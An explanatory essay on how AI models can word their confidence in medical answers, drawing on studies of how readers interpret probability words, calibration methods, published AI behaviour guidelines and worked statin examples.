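Reviewers can show an effect's size by adding "slightly" or "greatly", or by writing "results in little to no difference". To show certainty, they write that stockings on long flights "reduce" symptomless clots but only "may" reduce swelling. This wording suits medical answers well because it distinguishes a weakly supported effect from a small one. However, a lay reader could take "may" to mean only that an effect is possible, whereas reviewers use it to mean that the evidence favours an effect but is of low certainty.

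### How readers interpret the words

Publishing definitions of probability words doesn't ensure that readers follow them. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries. On average, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated the probability meant by "very likely". Printing the numerical range beside each word brought their estimates closer to the definitions.

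Words on drug labels can mislead people in the direction that matters most for statins. In European leaflets, "common" means that a side effect affects 1 to 10 in 100 users. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) tested this wording on 120 patients taking statins. Some were told that constipation was "common" and pancreatitis "rare", while others were given the rates as percentages.

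| Side effect | Stated rate | Average estimate after reading the word | Average estimate after reading the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 2.5% | 34% | 8% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 18% | 2% |

The numbers reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Statins cause muscle symptoms in about 1 in 100 people, so a model could correctly call them "common" under the European definition. A patient who interpreted the word as these readers did would expect about 34 in 100 people to have them.

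Readers also disagree with each other about how confident an answer sounds. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers in seven languages, with different degrees of confidence. About ten native speakers of each language read 80 of these answers. For each one, they gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to the answer being correct.

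English readers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average, and the averages for the other languages were between 22 and 29. Some people's ranges for the same phrase did not overlap. The true disagreement may be larger, because the researchers dropped six readers who rated confident phrases very low or doubtful ones very high. This was meant to catch people who weren't paying attention, but it could also have removed some who understood the words differently.

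Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident phrases as more confident than English speakers did. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most confident phrases than speakers of most other languages did. Differences between the languages might explain this, but GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language and may have chosen stronger ones in some. Ten readers are also too few to represent a language. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that translating a well-calibrated English answer preserves its stated confidence, and a number such as "27 in 1,000" is easier to translate than a phrase such as "fairly likely".

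### Choosing words to match the confidence

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, automated the choice of words. They first built a dictionary of hedging phrases. Three small language models rated how confident statements containing each phrase sounded, and the researchers fitted a Beta distribution, with parameters α and β, to the ratings. Its average is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means that the ratings agree more closely.

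The best-performing version of the method then works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 20 times, and software groups the answers by meaning.
2. The largest group supplies the answer and a raw confidence. If 16 of the 20 answers agree, α is 16, β is 4 and the average is 80%.
3. Platt scaling corrects the average, using other questions with known answers.
4. A program finds the five phrases in the dictionary whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
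5. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those phrases.

On three sets of general questions, rewriting cut the calibration error of five open-weight models' wording by 45% to 59% on average. The reduction was 30% to 62% when the researchers fitted the correction on one set and used it on another. Rewriting also did better than a prompt telling the model to express its uncertainty.

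These tests used language models in place of human readers. The researchers checked the models' ratings against human ones, but the same three models rated both the dictionary and the rewritten answers, so part of the method's success may come from the models agreeing with their own ratings. The method would also have the main weakness of repeated sampling, which measures consistency and not truth.

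Yeh and colleagues also propose a new measure of how far an answer would mislead its readers:

surprise = (α + β) × KL(belief after learning the truth ‖ belief before)

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The formula penalises a wrong answer more if all readers thought it sounded confident, which seems reasonable, but training a model on this measure alone would also reward understatement and ambiguity. When readers agree closely about what a phrase means, the average penalty is lowest if the stated odds are the square root of the true odds. A claim that is 90% likely to be true (odds of 9) would therefore score best if worded as 75% likely (odds of 3). When readers disagree enough about the phrase, the penalty falls almost to zero whether or not the answer is right. The fall in calibration error is therefore the better evidence for the method.

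Terranova and colleagues compared wording with other signs of confidence in 23 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling and then wording. The percentages that models gave for their own confidence were the worst calibrated, and tended to be multiples of 5. When a smaller group of models wrote free answers, wording did slightly better than token probabilities, but its calibration error was still 49 points. So for small models, a stated percentage is more precise than wording but no more accurate. This objection to percentages is weaker for frontier models, which do much better on some tests. GPT-5, for example, had an error of 6.3 points on medical exam questions.

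### Effects on users

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressions of uncertainty help people use a model's answers. They asked 404 people medical questions and let most of them read answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Most of the gain seems to have come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

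This supports first-person wording, at least for doubts about the model's own knowledge. It fits less well when the evidence is weak. "I'm not sure whether statins help healthy people over 70 live longer" could suggest that a better-informed source would know, when nobody does. "No trial has shown that they do" is more accurate.

The length of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

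Both experiments used questions with known answers, so people who doubted a wrong answer could be shown to be right. On statins, it would be useful to measure whether readers can say how many people benefit after reading an answer, and whether their decision fits what they said they care about.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how Claude should behave, makes calibration part of honesty. Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even if its conclusions conflict with the positions of official bodies. A model with access to STAREE could therefore be more confident about statins after 75 than the USPSTF was in 2022. This freedom could do harm if a model wrongly rates its own assessment of the evidence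 above an expert panel's.

The constitution describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". It also rules out creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements, which would cover the hedged statin answer discussed earlier. On political and social topics, it calls for balance, and for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. For statins, this would mean giving several perspectives on whether a daily pill is worth taking, but not on whether statins prevent heart attacks.

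OpenAI announced the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the document's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to an older one in philosophy and practice.

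An earlier version, from OpenAI (2025), gave more specific advice about uncertainty, some of which the company may since have dropped. Models were to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. They were to use everyday phrases such as "I think", give percentages for their own uncertainty only when asked, and use round numbers or ranges for uncertain quantities. On disputed topics, they were to give each view space in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence, and to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when many people believe a vaccine myth, and the rule did not specify which should count for more.

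That version also ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. A model should then sound confident only when it is at least 88% likely to be right. If a confident wrong answer is worth −0.6 points instead of −2, the order is the same, but hedging is never the best choice. A developer who trains on such a ranking therefore also has to choose the gaps between outcomes, and a proper scoring rule is one way to do so.

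### A method, and three answers about statins

The following steps combine the findings above with the earlier sections:

1. Answer the question in the first sentence.
2. Make each claim separately, with the confidence that its own evidence supports.
3. Give effects as numbers of people, with and without the treatment where possible, and over a stated time.
4. Separate what the trials found from how much the person might care about it.
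5. Name the facts that would change the answer.
6. Ask for the most important fact that is missing.

The question comes last because people can use a provisional answer while they look up their cholesterol. OpenAI's 2025 guidance similarly advised models to attempt most requests and then say what further information would help. The third step has an exception for people who may not want the figures, such as the person in Anthropic's constitution who faces a difficult diagnosis and may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to succeed. A model can offer to give such figures instead of stating them at once.

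Suppose three people ask whether they should take a statin. The first has had a heart attack.

> Yes, unless a statin has caused you serious problems before. If 100 people with artery disease take an effective dose for five years, about 10 avoid a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The evidence for this is very strong. Statins cause muscle pain or weakness in about 1 in 100 people, usually in the first year, and serious muscle damage in about 1 in 10,000 a year. They also slightly raise the risk of diabetes, mostly in people already close to it. Most people would think the benefit is worth these risks, but the decision is yours. If you have reacted badly to a statin, your doctor may suggest a different drug or dose. Have you taken a statin before?

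The second is a healthy 72-year-old.

> A statin is probably worth taking if you don't much mind a daily pill. Of 1,000 healthy people your age, about 91 will have a first heart attack, stroke or similar event in the next six years without a statin, and about 64 with one. That is about 27 fewer, though the true figure could be from 16 to 36. Statins almost certainly prevent heart attacks at your age and probably prevent some strokes. No trial has shown that they help healthy people over 70 live longer or avoid disability, but a small gain is possible. The drug will cause muscle symptoms in about 10 of the 1,000 and diabetes in very roughly 12. It is reasonable to decline if you dislike taking medicine every day. Diabetes or kidney disease would strengthen the case for a statin, and the benefit is less certain for people who are frail. Do any of these apply to you?

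The third is 40 and at low risk.

> A statin probably isn't worth taking yet, unless you want to reduce even a small risk. If your chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event in the next six years is about 2%, 20 in 1,000 people like you will have one. A statin would probably prevent about 6 of those events, assuming it cuts your risk by the same proportion as in older people. It would also cause muscle symptoms in about 10 of the 1,000. Your benefit would probably grow with age, but no trial has followed people for decades, so nobody knows how much you would gain by starting now instead of at 50 or 55. Very high cholesterol, or a parent or sibling who had a heart attack young, could change this answer. Do you know your LDL cholesterol?

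All three answers describe the same drug, but the first is firm, the second depends on a preference and the third leans against treatment. In the second answer, "almost certainly" applies only to the claim about heart attacks, so it doesn't make the other claims sound stronger than they are.

The answers also leave things out. The second gives no range for muscle symptoms or diabetes, and "very roughly" is the only sign that the diabetes figure comes from other patients and doses. A fuller version would be more exact but harder to read, and Steyvers and colleagues' result suggests the extra length might also make readers trust it too much.

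### The objection that numbers suggest false precision

"27 fewer per 1,000" is an estimate from one trial, but it may sound like a measured fact about the reader's future. The obvious remedy is to give a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

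Vague words can also lose information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) reports that rounding a large set of geopolitical forecasts to categories like those US intelligence analysts use consistently made the forecasts less accurate. But these forecasters had practised and been scored, unlike most people who judge medical evidence, so their finer distinctions may have been unusually well founded.

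The objection is stronger against a percentage for the model's own confidence. The figure of 27 comes from counting events in a trial, and anyone can check it. If a model gives 87% as its confidence that statins prevent strokes, the number may come only from a habit of writing such numbers. The calculation behind the 87% in this section also used only one trial and ignored the evidence from younger people. "Probably" is a fairer summary, and a model could add "roughly 9 in 10" for someone who wants a number. An exact percentage would be justified if a tester had compared the model's past percentages with what later trials found.

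### The objection that people want a plain recommendation

Someone who asks "Should I take a statin?" may want a yes or a no. Each of the three answers begins with a recommendation, though six steps could look like a way to avoid giving one. It is harder to decide whether a model is entitled to make a recommendation, since the right choice depends on how the person weighs cardiovascular events, side effects and taking pills.

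The calculation from the statins section can show how much the recommendation depends on those weights. The table below gives the break-even burden of the pills, counting diabetes as a fifth as bad as an average cardiovascular event and muscle symptoms as a twentieth as bad. The last column assumes that an average event is as bad as losing a year of good health.

| Person | Events prevented per 1,000 | Left after side effects | Burden that would cancel the benefit |
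|---|---|---|---|
| After a heart attack, over five years | 100 | 97.5 | About 36 days of good health |
| Healthy 72-year-old, over six years | 27 | 24.1 | Nearly 9 days |
| Low-risk 40-year-old, over six years | 6 | 3.1 | About 1 day |

For someone who has had a heart attack, declining statins makes sense only if they intensely dislike taking pills, so a plain "yes" leaves out very little. For the 40-year-old, spending an extra minute a day on the pill would be enough to cancel the benefit. A plain "no" would suit many people that age, but those who don't mind pills at all wouldn't learn that the decision is close. The model should therefore give a plain answer unless a reasonable preference could change it, in which case it should include the preference, as in "Probably yes, if you don't much mind taking a daily pill".

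Some people will read only the first sentence, so a model has good reason to state any condition its answer depends on there and give the numbers soon after.
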